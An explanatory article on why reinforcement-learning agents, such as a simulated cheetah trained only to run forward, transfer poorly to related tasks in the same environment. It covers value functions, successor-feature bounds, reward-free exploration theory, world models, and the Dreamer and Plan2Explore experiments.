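# Why reinforcement-learning agents trained on one task can fail at closely related tasks in the same environment

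## The tasks, the agents and what counts as failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward. The method has produced agents that play Go, master Atari games and control robots. In *URLB*, a benchmark for agents that must adapt to new tasks, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) point out that each of these agents could solve only the task it had trained on.

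Researchers often study this problem with a simulated "cheetah", a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. A good agent learns to make it run forward at almost nine metres per second. If the task then changes to running backward or turning somersaults, what the agent has learned is of very little use, even though the legs, the ground and gravity are the same. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, found that an agent trained only to run forward did about as well on three other movements as one that had explored at random.

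How surprising this is depends on what we think the agent learned. Training produces a policy, a set of network weights, sometimes a model of the environment, and a store of recorded experience. Someone could try to reuse any of these on a new task, and "it cannot run backward" means something different depending on which one they reuse.

### Environment, reward and policy

At every time step the environment is in some state s, which for the cheetah means the positions and velocities of its body and joints. The agent picks an action a, here six numbers that drive the joints. A transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the physics, produces the next state s′, and a reward function R returns a number. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis by Jeen (2024), adopts the convention that a reward function defines a task. Running forward and running backward are then two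 tasks in one environment, because P is the same and only R differs. An agent can also break down when the physics changes or when only the scenery does, but those are separate problems. Jeen's example of a change in physics is a thermostat controller that moves from a residential building to an office. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for measuring how brittle agents are to changes in scenery, such as a different background or camera angle.

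A policy π is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its action. To improve its policy an agent usually also learns a value function, a prediction of the rewards still to come. The value of taking action a in state s, and following π from then on, obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state under the same policy, E is the average over possible next states, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the equation includes R, a value function for forward running predicts only future forward-running reward. Under a new reward, its values are wrong even in states the agent has visited thousands of times. The physics P does not include R, so a learned model of the physics looks more promising to carry over.

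Only some agents learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. These model-based agents use it to generate synthetic experience, whereas model-free agents learn a policy, a value function or both directly from real experience. Dreamer, the agent in the cheetah experiment, relies heavily on synthetic experience. Its world model compresses each camera image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change under a given action. Two further networks, an actor (the policy) and a value network, then learn from the predicted sequences. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) still takes this approach, using reinforcement learning to improve the policy inside a learned model, without any action in the environment. Dreamer's world model also includes a reward predictor, which trains jointly with the rest, so the old task can influence what the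 model represents.

Many agents of both kinds keep replay data, the stored record of states, actions and next states they have experienced. This record stays valid whatever the reward was at the time, so a researcher can later compute a different task's reward for every step, which is known as relabelling. Relabelling requires no new interaction, but it cannot add states that the agent never visited. Coverage is how much of the environment's states and actions the data contain. It also matters for world models such as Dreamer's, which learns from the replay data and starts its predicted sequences from states in them.

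### The simulated bodies and their scores

Most of the bodies come from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a free collection released as a standard set of tests. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, adds the quadruped. In the table, state variables are the numbers that specify the body's position and motion, and controls are the numbers the agent chooses at each step.

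| Body | Description | State variables | Controls | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | two-legged runner, vertical plane | 18 | 6 | run forward, run backward, flip |
| Walker | upright biped, vertical plane | 18 | 6 | stand, walk, run, flip |
| Hopper | one leg, vertical plane | 14 | 4 | stand, hop, hop backward, flip |
| Quadruped | four legs, three dimensions | 56 | 12 | stand, walk, run, jump |
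| Humanoid | simplified human figure, three dimensions | 54 | 21 | stand, walk, run |

Other researchers added several of these tasks later. For example, URLB includes the walker's flip and the quadruped's jump, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) includes the hopper's backward hop. The three planar bodies cannot fall sideways, which removes one way to fail. There are also larger humanoids, such as the one in *RLZero* (2024), which has 69 controls.

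Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1000 steps, so the total score lies between 0 and 1000. According to *dm_control*, a score of 1000 is usually unattainable, but anything under 800 is certainly sub-optimal.

### The four cheetah rewards

The original suite gives the cheetah one task, running forward. Sekar and colleagues added three more. With v for the forward velocity in metres per second and ω for the forward angular velocity in radians per second, the reward at each step is:

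- run forward: max(0, min(v/10, 1))
- run backward: max(0, min(−v/10, 1))
- flip forward: max(0, min(ω/5, 1))
- flip backward: max(0, min(−ω/5, 1))

Running therefore earns the maximum score at 10 metres per second, and flipping earns it at 5 radians per second, or one full turn about every 1.3 seconds. If the cheetah always moves forward and stays below 10 metres per second, its average speed in metres per second is its forward score divided by 100.

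An agent that runs forward perfectly, with v = 10 at every step, gets a forward reward of min(1, 1) = 1 per step, or 1000 over 1000 steps. Its backward reward is max(0, min(−1, 1)) = max(0, −1) = 0 per step, or 0 in total. No step can give a positive reward on both tasks, so the forward and backward scores of any one episode add up to at most 1000. An agent that scores 890 on the forward task can therefore score at most 110 on the backward task in the same episode.

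Rewards in the Control Suite version can't fall below zero, so a score of 0 on backward running doesn't show whether the cheetah stood still or sprinted forward. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) uses an older version of the task without this floor, in which the reward is the forward velocity minus a small penalty on the size of the actions. If the sign of the velocity were reversed in that version, a cheetah sprinting forward would lose at least ten points a step, while one standing still would lose nothing.

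Flip scores need a different caution, because a cheetah can earn points on the flip tasks just by running forward. Its body rocks as it runs, so ω keeps changing sign. Suppose the rocking cancels out over time and averages 1 radian per second in size. The positive and negative parts of ω then each average half a radian per second in size, so each flip task gives an average reward of 0.1 per step, and the cheetah collects about 100 points on both without ever turning over.

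The choice of transfer task, a task used to test the agent but not to train it, also determines how much a result can show. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the cheetah's walking reward rises with forward velocity and stops increasing at 2 metres per second, so an agent that already runs forward fast earns the maximum reward without learning anything new. The humanoid's reward depends on horizontal speed, and Tassa and colleagues remark that running backward or sideways is a possible solution, so a change of direction does not by itself make a new task for the humanoid.

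Definitions also differ between papers. The same 2026 work bases the reward for the walker's flip on angular momentum instead of angular velocity, and *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) uses the magnitude of the angular momentum, so forward and backward flips count equally. Flip scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

### Four tests of transfer

The crudest test keeps the old policy and changes only the reward used to score it. The forward runner's score of 0 on backward running is a result of this kind, and it can be calculated without running the simulator. Nothing in the policy's input specifies the task, so the cheetah runs forward whichever reward is used. This failure is trivial and doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything general about its body.

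Continuing to train from the old weights is a much more generous test, because the agent can gather experience of the new task and may end up performing well even if the old weights were worth little. In the protocol of Laskin and colleagues, the agent starts with the weights from its earlier training and an empty replay buffer, trains on the new task for 100,000 steps, and is compared with the same algorithm starting from random weights. Their earlier training uses no task reward, but the procedure works just as well for an agent that has specialised in one task. Failure means that the old weights gave no head start or were a handicap.

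The cheetah experiment used neither method. Sekar and colleagues drop the old policy and train a new one inside the old world model. They compute the new task's reward for every step of the replay data and fit a reward predictor to the results. They then train a new actor and value network on sequences that the world model predicts. The agent has no further interaction with the real environment until the new policy is scored there, so the test is zero-shot. A bad score is harder to explain away because the world model was trained on the same body and physics, but the score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the predicted motion, the reward predictor or the policy's training.

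Researchers can also train a new policy directly on relabelled replay data, without a world model. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, call the three steps collect, relabel and learn. An agent gathers a dataset, the researchers compute the new reward for each step in it, and a new policy learns from that fixed dataset alone, which is known as offline reinforcement learning. In their experiments, they update the policy 500,000 times and then run it for ten episodes in the environment. If the agent pursued a reward while gathering data, they call that reward's task the data task, to distinguish it from the transfer task. They also note that the first phase produces a dataset in their work, whereas in URLB it produces a policy.

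One agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. An agent that wanders through many postures and gaits may collect excellent data even if its policy is no good for any task. An agent that runs forward very well may collect poor data.

### Two meanings of "no better than random"

Failure also needs a yardstick, and the usual one is chance. The phrase "no better than random" can refer to either of two things.

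One baseline for failure is an agent that picks every action at random and learns nothing. In tests by Ortiz and colleagues, random actions averaged 6.8 on the cheetah's forward run, 40.1 on the walker's walk and 1.1 on the humanoid's walk, while their expert agents averaged 890.5, 957.8 and 766.0 on the same tasks. An agent that scores near the random averages has shown no competence at the task.

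It may instead mean the random-data baseline, in which the agent acts randomly only while gathering data. A policy then learns either from those data or inside a world model trained on them. Yarats and colleagues include a random collector of this kind among their methods, and Sekar and colleagues also use this baseline for comparison.

The distinction hardly matters for the cheetah's forward run. After 3.5 million environment steps, the random-data baseline of Sekar and colleagues scored 0.78, against 888.84 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward throughout. Random actions probably produce almost no running for a model to learn from. The distinction does matter for the walker, because the same baseline scored 766.41 on its walking task, about nineteen times what random actions score. A policy that matches the random-data baseline can therefore be useless or walk tolerably well, depending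 on the body.

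## What theory says one reward can and cannot teach

The failure appears even in an environment with two states, five actions and no randomness, which is small enough to solve by hand. The example uses no neural network, so poor training cannot be the cause.

### A runner with two postures

For example, a runner can be either standing or crouching. Its reward at each step is the distance it moves to the right, and the discount factor is 0.9.

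| Posture | Action | Forward reward | Next posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | step right | +1 | standing |
| Standing | idle | 0 | standing |
| Standing | crouch | 0 | crouching |
| Crouching | bound right | +2 | standing |
| Crouching | push left | −1 | crouching |

The runner starts upright. If it steps right forever, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The only serious rival is to crouch and bound over and over, which comes to 9.47. Stepping right is therefore the best policy. From a crouch, the best plan is to bound right and then keep stepping, for 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The Bellman equation now gives the value of each action when standing, provided the runner acts as well as possible afterwards:

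- step right: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- idle: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- crouch: 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9

If the task is reversed, so that the reward is the distance moved to the left, every reward changes sign. Changing the sign of every value too and picking the largest does not give the best behavior. The three values would become −10, −9 and −9.9, and the largest is −9, so the runner would idle. Idling leaves it standing, so it would idle forever and earn 0. It could have earned 9 by crouching once and then pushing left at every step: 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

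The old value of crouching was 9.9 because a forward runner follows a crouch with a big bound to the right. The negated value, −9.9, is wrong for a runner that should move left, because it is still calculated as if that bound came next. Once crouched, the runner would choose correctly, since the negated values are −11 for bounding and −8.9 for pushing left. But it never crouches, because the negated value of crouching is too low.

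The negated values recommend a policy of idling when standing and pushing left when crouching. A second round of calculation corrects the mistake by working out that policy's true values on the reversed task. Crouching is now worth 10, so going into a crouch is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 0 for idling. But this calculation requires data on what pushing left does, and the trained forward runner provides none because it never crouches.

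### Why the values do not simply change sign

An action's discounted count is the number of times a policy uses it, with later uses counting for less. The policy's return is the sum, over all actions, of each action's discounted count times its reward. The table gives these counts for four policies that start from standing.

| Policy | Discounted uses | Forward return | Reversed return |
|---|---|---|---|
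| Step right forever | step right 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Idle forever | idle 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crouch, then push left forever | crouch 1, push left 9 | −9 | 9 |
| Crouch and bound, repeatedly | crouch 5.26, bound right 4.74 | 9.47 | −9.47 |

The visit counts depend on the policy and the physics but not on the reward, so for a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the return, and flipping the reward's sign flips the return's sign. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, write this as Q = M r, where M holds the discounted future visits to every state and r lists the reward of every state.

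The optimal value is the largest entry in a column, and a different policy can achieve it in each column. It is 10 in the forward column and 9 in the reversed one. If optimal values were linear in the reward, the reversed value would be −10. An agent that has learned the counts for its own running policy can work out exactly how badly that policy would do at running backward, but it can't use them to work out how well another policy would do. Forward-backward representations address this by learning M for a whole family of policies.

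Linearity also explains why one policy cannot serve both directions without information about which task it is on. Ollivier (2025) proves in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that when a single policy has to cover several rewards, the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward. For the two-posture runner, the forward and reversed rewards average 0 for every action, so all policies have the same average return. The cheetah's rewards cannot fall below zero, so their average is |v|/20 up to 10 metres per second, and the best single policy makes the cheetah sprint in whichever direction it can run faster.

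### How close a new task has to be

An agent might still do well on a new task if it has already learned a similar one. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a guarantee. It writes every reward as a weighted sum, r = φ · w, where φ is a list of features of the step, such as the distance moved, and w is a list of weights specific to the task. The features are the same for all tasks. For every policy it has learned, the agent stores the discounted sum of future features, called successor features. Multiplying these by a new task's weights gives the old policy's value on that task, with no further learning.

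The agent then compares every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the stored values are exact, this does at least as well as every stored policy. With only one stored policy, the method is the same shortcut that left the runner idling. The guarantee held there too, since idling earned 0 and stepping right would have earned −10.

A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy on a new task i:

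loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the largest size the feature list can take, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the distance between the weights of the new task and those of an old task j, and the minimum selects the nearest old task. The last term, ε, is the largest error in the stored values. The distance matters because similar rewards give similar returns. If two rewards never differ by more than d in one step, the returns of any fixed policy under them differ by at most d/(1 − γ). The old policy can fall short of the new task's best policy by up to twice that amount, because the old policy may earn less on the new task than on the old one, while the best policy may earn more. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), uses the largest difference between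 two rewards directly.

The runner has one feature, the distance it moves to the right, whose magnitude is at most 2. The feature's weight is 1 on the forward task and −1 on the reversed one, a difference of 2. With exact values, the bound on the loss is 2/(0.1) × 2 × 2 = 80, while the actual loss was 9. Each step earns between −2 and 2, so every return lies between −20 and 20, and the returns of any two policies differ by at most 40. A bound of 80 therefore holds for any policy.

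The same happens for every exactly reversed reward. The distance from w to −w is 2‖w‖, so the bound is 4φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ). The range of rewards alone limits the gap between two policies to half of that. The bound is tighter than this limit only if the new weights are closer to some old task's weights than to zero. If the new and old weight vectors have equal length, the angle between them must be under 60 degrees.

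The floor at zero keeps the cheetah's backward reward from being the exact negative of its forward reward, but the bound is still uninformative. If the two rewards themselves are the features, the tasks have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, and φ_max is 1. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 28.3, while all returns lie between 0 and 10.

An agent can still succeed when the bound is uninformative. Suppose the runner has also learned a second task that seems unrelated to running left, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in a crouch. Its best policy there is to go down and then push left forever, because pushing left keeps it down. On the reversed running task, this policy scores 9. An agent that has learned both policies compares them, crouches, and performs perfectly, even though the bound is still an uninformative 63.

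This suggests that training on a variety of tasks may matter more than training on one that closely matches the new task. In an experiment by Barreto and colleagues, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach 12 target positions but trained on only four. As it learned each of the four, it also got better at reaching the others, including the eight it never trained on.

The theorem requires stored values to be accurate to within ε for every state and action, but a neural network that learned from one gait may be badly wrong about actions it hardly tried, which would make ε large. The bound also multiplies ε by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.99.

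### What the data have to contain

Suppose instead that the researcher discards the old values and relearns everything from the replay data. The trained forward runner's record contains only one kind of entry, in which the runner is standing, steps right, and is still standing. Imagine a second world that is identical except that when the crouching runner pushes left, it slips and slides one unit to the right. Stepping right is still the best forward policy, with the same value of 10, so a trained runner leaves an identical record. On the reversed task, the runner should crouch in the first world and idle in the second, so no algorithm can get both right from the record alone.

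*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much experience is enough for any reward in environments with a finite number of states. The agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary chose. Without acting again, it relabels its experience with this reward and computes a policy that is guaranteed to be near-optimal.

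For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, then uses a standard learner to find policies that get there as often as possible. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random. The algorithm then gathers data with a random mixture of all these policies, estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions, and gives the estimates to a planner along with the new reward. It ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect any policy's return.

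The resulting data meet a standard of coverage. In every state that matters, no policy takes any action more than 2SAH times as often as that action appears there in the data, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. For the runner, with episodes of ten steps, that limit is 2 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 120. The trained forward runner never pushes left, so its data would not meet the standard under any finite limit. Learning agents usually explore a little, though. If the runner acts at random on 5% of its steps and follows the forward policy otherwise, it pushes left about once in 2,400 steps, whereas the best left-moving policy does so on almost every step. That is a ratio of about 2,400, twenty times the limit.

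The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best return for every reward, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². If the agent knows a single reward in advance, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Preparing for every reward therefore takes up to S times as many episodes as preparing for one, or a thousand times as many in an environment with a thousand states.

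The extra factor arises because judging an action under one reward requires roughly one number, the average value of the states that follow, while judging it under all rewards requires the probability of each following state. The proof of the lower bound uses a state that leads to many dead ends with almost equal probabilities. If rewards can be placed on the dead ends in enough different ways, the learner has to learn all of these probabilities. The full construction contains many such states.

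Learning for a handful of tasks takes far fewer episodes than learning for an unlimited number of rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an algorithm for N fixed rewards that needs on the order of H³SA log(N)/ε² episodes. For the four cheetah tasks, log N is about 1.4, and the extra factor of S is gone. The gap between learning for unlimited rewards and learning for one can also close when the environment has more structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports this result for linear Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state are a linear function of known features.

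An agent can get good coverage without visiting states one by one. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) simultaneously reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the agent computes its own exploration reward during the first phase, similar to the intrinsic rewards in practical agents. Random actions are not a safe substitute because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a random walk can take exponentially long to reach distant parts of an environment.

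None of these formulas gives a usable number for the cheetah, because its state has 18 continuous variables, and dividing each into only ten intervals would make 10¹⁸ states. Practical agents rely on neural networks, which apply what they learned in one state to similar states. A network trained on examples of legs pushing against the ground in one direction may predict the effect of the opposite push quite well. But as the two worlds above show, its predictions about unseen states are right only if its built-in tendencies happen to fit the physics, and the mathematics can't determine how often they do.

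### What a faulty model costs

An approximate world model can make a planner underrate the best policy or overrate a worse one. The analysis by Jin and colleagues separates these errors by splitting the loss into the error in the predicted return of the best policy, the planner's own shortfall, and the error in the predicted return of the policy it chooses. Either model error can make the runner idle. If the model wrongly predicts that pushing left goes nowhere, crouching looks pointless, so the runner idles. If the model wrongly predicts that idling drifts two units to the left, the runner idles to collect a reward that does not exist. Planners look for the highest predicted return, so they are prone to choosing policies whose returns the model overestimates.

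A model trained on poor data may be good enough if it ranks the options correctly. Suppose the model predicts that a push moves the runner 0.1 units to the left instead of 1. Crouching then has a predicted return of 0.9, which is still higher than the 0 for idling, so the runner crouches and collects the full 9.

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) prove that when many tasks share the same physics, a planner that explores and learns those physics has an advantage over an imitator that copies expert actions. After K episodes, the planner's loss on each task shrinks like 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which its average loss is at least of order HS|C|/K, capped at H, where |C| is the number of tasks. The planner can use each transition it explores to learn about every task, whereas an expert's action shows only what to do on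 one.

The planner in this theorem chooses its own exploration, so the guarantee does not extend to a model trained on data from a forward runner. The guarantee is also conservative. By the formula, the planner has an advantage only when there are more than about H⁴SA/ε tasks, which is 600,000 for the two-posture runner with ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1.

### Models that the old task has shaped

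Good coverage does not help if the model learns only what the old task requires. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies such models and calls two of them value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for given sets of policies and value functions. A model that is value equivalent to the environment may be wrong about what happens next, as long as the errors cancel in the values.

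For example, suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 on the forward task and half the time to one worth 12. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 11, gives the same update, so it works perfectly for that task. On a new task, the first two states may be worth 0 and the third 9. The action's true average value is then 0, but the model gives 9.

Each additional value function rules out some of these wrong models. Suppose an environment has 100 states and five actions, and the set of policies is varied enough to test all five actions in every state. Grimm and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can then vary in at most 50,000 − 500k dimensions, where k is the number of independent value functions. This limit reaches zero at k = 100, when only the true transition probabilities are left. An agent trained on one reward learns a few value functions, those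 of the policies it goes through as it improves, so the transition probabilities may still be free to vary in almost all of the 50,000 dimensions.

Such models are still useful because a small network cannot represent everything, and it does better on its task if it leaves out what the task does not need. In experiments on two small grid environments and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability to disregard irrelevant aspects of the environment as the purpose of the principle. But a model that leaves out details irrelevant to running forward may lack information the agent needs for a somersault.

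How far this applies depends on how the agent trains its model. Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, as an application of value equivalence, though with many policies and many functions. A model trained to predict next states is penalized for getting them wrong, but only on the recorded steps, so errors in states missing from the data don't raise its loss. The forward runner's next-state model would have a perfect loss without having learned what pushing left does. Either mechanism could affect Dreamer, because its model also learns from the reward.

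### What competence at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at enough tasks has to understand the physics of its environment. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are to reach some state eventually or on the next step. Longer goals chain these into a sequence, whose length is called the depth. A goal may also offer alternatives joined by "or".

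The theorem rests on several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the physics never changes. The agent observes the full state and acts without randomness. Finally, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query such an agent can then reconstruct the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

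√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5, a failure rate δ of 10% and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.075.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action has a certain outcome 70% of the time. The agent will try the action ten times and must commit in advance to one of two goals: the outcome occurs at most r times, or more than r times. A competent agent picks "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" as r increases. The ideal agent switches at r = 7. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, even if the agent has no component recognizable as a world model.

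A forward runner does not meet the assumptions, because it has one goal. Richens and colleagues note that determining the physics fully requires the optimal policies for several goals. In the previous example, the trained runner steps right in both worlds, so we cannot learn from its behaviour what a push to the left would do. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals for the very next step, need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal, not how likely that action is to succeed.

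The theorem does not prove that narrow agents lack a world model. Dreamer has an explicit one, whatever its task. Running also requires a long sequence of coordinated movements, so a running policy presumably encodes something about the physics close to that gait, though the theorem cannot be used to measure how much. The theorem's error bound is loose for rare transitions, so even a general agent may not have learned them.

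The assumptions seem stricter than the result needs. The proof uses only n goals of a particular type, so a modest set of training tasks might be enough. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The reconstructed physics was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

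Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two restrictions that would exclude most robots. The agent may now act partly at random and may see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half and the reconstruction is less precise. In the numerical example above, the limit on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. Cifuentes also shows that much smaller sets of goals are enough. The theorem still assumes a finite number of states, so it applies to a body with continuous joints only by analogy.

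### When a mirror solves the task

There is one case in which an agent can reverse its task for free. Suppose the body and the physics are mirror-symmetric: if we reflect a state and an action, the result is the reflection of what would have happened otherwise. With m for the reflection, this means P(m s′ | m s, m a) = P(s′ | s, a). Suppose also that the new task rewards each step exactly as the old task rewarded its mirror image. The new policy is then to reflect what the agent observes, look up the old policy's action, and reflect that action back:

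π_new(s) = m π_old(m s)

Every sequence of movements has a mirror image with the same probability and total reward, so the new policy scores the same as the old one. The agent needs neither new data nor a world model.

The two-posture runner lacks this symmetry because it can step right when standing but cannot step left. If it could step left and had no crouch, swapping left and right would solve the reversed task with a return of 10. In this simpler world, even the negated values would make the runner step left, because they are −8 for stepping left, −9 for idling and −10 for stepping right.

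Most animals and robots have left-right mirror symmetry, which cannot turn a forward run into a backward one. Reflecting a human body swaps the left and right legs, so a left turn becomes a right turn, but a forward walk stays forward. For a front-back reflection to reverse the run, the front of the body would have to match the back, with joints that bend equally well in both directions.

The planar cheetah has an asymmetrical body. In *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence*, Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2023) trained world models on data from agents that had learned one of the four cheetah tasks, then used the models to imitate demonstrations of the other tasks. This worked less well than the same procedure on the walker. They suggest that the cheetah's asymmetry makes the four behaviours quite different, which limits how much can carry over from one to another. This explanation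 is plausible, but they did not test it on a symmetrical cheetah, and they mention other difficulties. A flipping cheetah spends much of its time in the air, where its actions hardly matter, and the cheetah's controller runs at 50 steps a second, compared with 20 for the walker.

Even on a perfectly symmetrical body, an ordinary neural network would not learn the reflection from forward running alone. A researcher would have to build the symmetry into the network or add a mirrored copy of every recorded step to the training data. If the symmetry is only approximate, the reflected policy is not guaranteed to work. A fast gait depends on precise timing, and a small difference between the front and back legs might make the body fall.

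## The experiment with a cheetah trained only to run forward

The claim that a cheetah trained to run forward learns almost nothing useful for other movements comes largely from one test by Sekar and colleagues. They had built Plan2Explore, an agent that explores without a task before learning specific ones, and wanted to know whether its world model was more general than that of a Dreamer agent trained only to run forward. Both agents use the same kind of world model and train a policy inside it in the same way, so they differ mostly in how they gather data.

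### How Dreamer learns to run

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes Dreamer, an agent designed to learn from camera images. At each step, Dreamer receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image (12,288 numbers), with no direct reading of the cheetah's joints or speed. An encoder network compresses the image into a list of features. A recurrent network, which has a memory, combines these features with the previous internal state and the previous action to produce the new internal state s. The memory is necessary because a single image shows the cheetah's posture but not how fast it is moving.

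A second route to the internal state makes imagination possible. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, without the next image. Two more networks read the internal state: a decoder reconstructs the image o from it, and a reward predictor estimates the reward r. All of these parts train together on recorded sequences, to maximize at every step

ln q(o | s) + ln q(r | s) − KL( p ‖ q )

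The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image, and the second is high when the reward prediction is right. The last term penalizes the difference between p, the state inferred using the new image, and q, the state that the transition model predicted without it. When the penalty is low, the model can predict future states without new images.

Dreamer then trains its policy entirely on predictions. Starting from internal states in the replay data, the actor chooses actions and the transition model predicts their consequences for 15 steps. The reward predictor scores each imagined step, and a value network estimates the discounted reward after the fifteenth. That estimate matters a lot because the discount factor is 0.99. If every step earned the same reward, the 15 imagined steps would account for only 14% of the discounted total. Because every part is a neural network, Dreamer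 can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted return, and it adjusts the actor to increase that return. The world model stays fixed during this stage.

Finally, the actor runs in the real environment and adds an episode to the replay data. Dreamer starts with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it adds random noise to the actor's choices.

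The forward-running task can therefore affect the world model in two ways. The internal state has to predict the reward, among other things, and the actor, which is trained to maximize that reward, determines what data the model learns from.

### How Plan2Explore explores

Plan2Explore keeps this machinery and replaces the task reward with an intrinsic one. Alongside the world model, it trains an ensemble of five small networks. Each takes the model's internal state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 features that the encoder will extract from the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they give different answers about situations that the data do not cover. With μ_k for the prediction of network k, μ′ for the average prediction and K = 5, the intrinsic reward is their variance:

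D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_k ( μ_k(s, a) − μ′ )²

Suppose the five networks predict 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for one feature. The average is 0.4, the squared differences add up to 0.10, and the disagreement is 0.10/4 = 0.025. After the agent tries the action and the result is added to the training data, the networks predict 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. Disagreement falls by a factor of 100 to 0.00025, so the agent has little reason to repeat the action.

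Exploration is a loop:

1. Train the world model on all the data so far.
2. Train the five predictors on the same data.
3. Train an exploration policy inside the world model, with disagreement as its reward.
4. Run that policy in the environment and add what happens to the data.

The reward changes as the loop runs because each new episode makes some part of the environment less interesting. The loop also partly corrects itself. If the world model wrongly predicts a strange state that the cheetah cannot reach, the policy will steer the cheetah toward it, and the failed attempt becomes training data.

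When exploration ends, the agent receives a reward function and trains a new policy in imagination, using the relabelling procedure described earlier. It can reuse the same stored data and world model for any number of tasks.

### Why disagreement tracks what can be learned

Sekar and colleagues justify the variance formula with information theory. An efficient explorer should choose the action whose outcome, on average, gives the most information about how the environment works. If h is the next set of image features and w stands for the unknown correct predictor, this expected information gain is

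I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct predictor, which is pure noise. The difference is the part that experience can remove.

The ensemble represents the agent's beliefs about w, with each of the five networks treated as equally likely to be right. Each network predicts the center of a bell curve with a fixed width, so the noise term is the same for every action and can be ignored when comparing actions. That leaves the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the five bell curves combined. This entropy has no simple formula, but it grows as the centers move apart, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the centers instead.

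The substitution works best when the predictions are close together compared with the width of the curves, because the information gain is then roughly proportional to the variance. It fails when they are far apart, because a single observation can provide at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, by revealing which of the five networks is right, whereas the variance has no upper limit. An agent that maximizes variance will therefore overrate actions for which the predictions are far apart. This may not matter much for the cheetah. Sekar and colleagues multiply the disagreement by 10,000 before using it as a reward, which suggests that the raw values were small.

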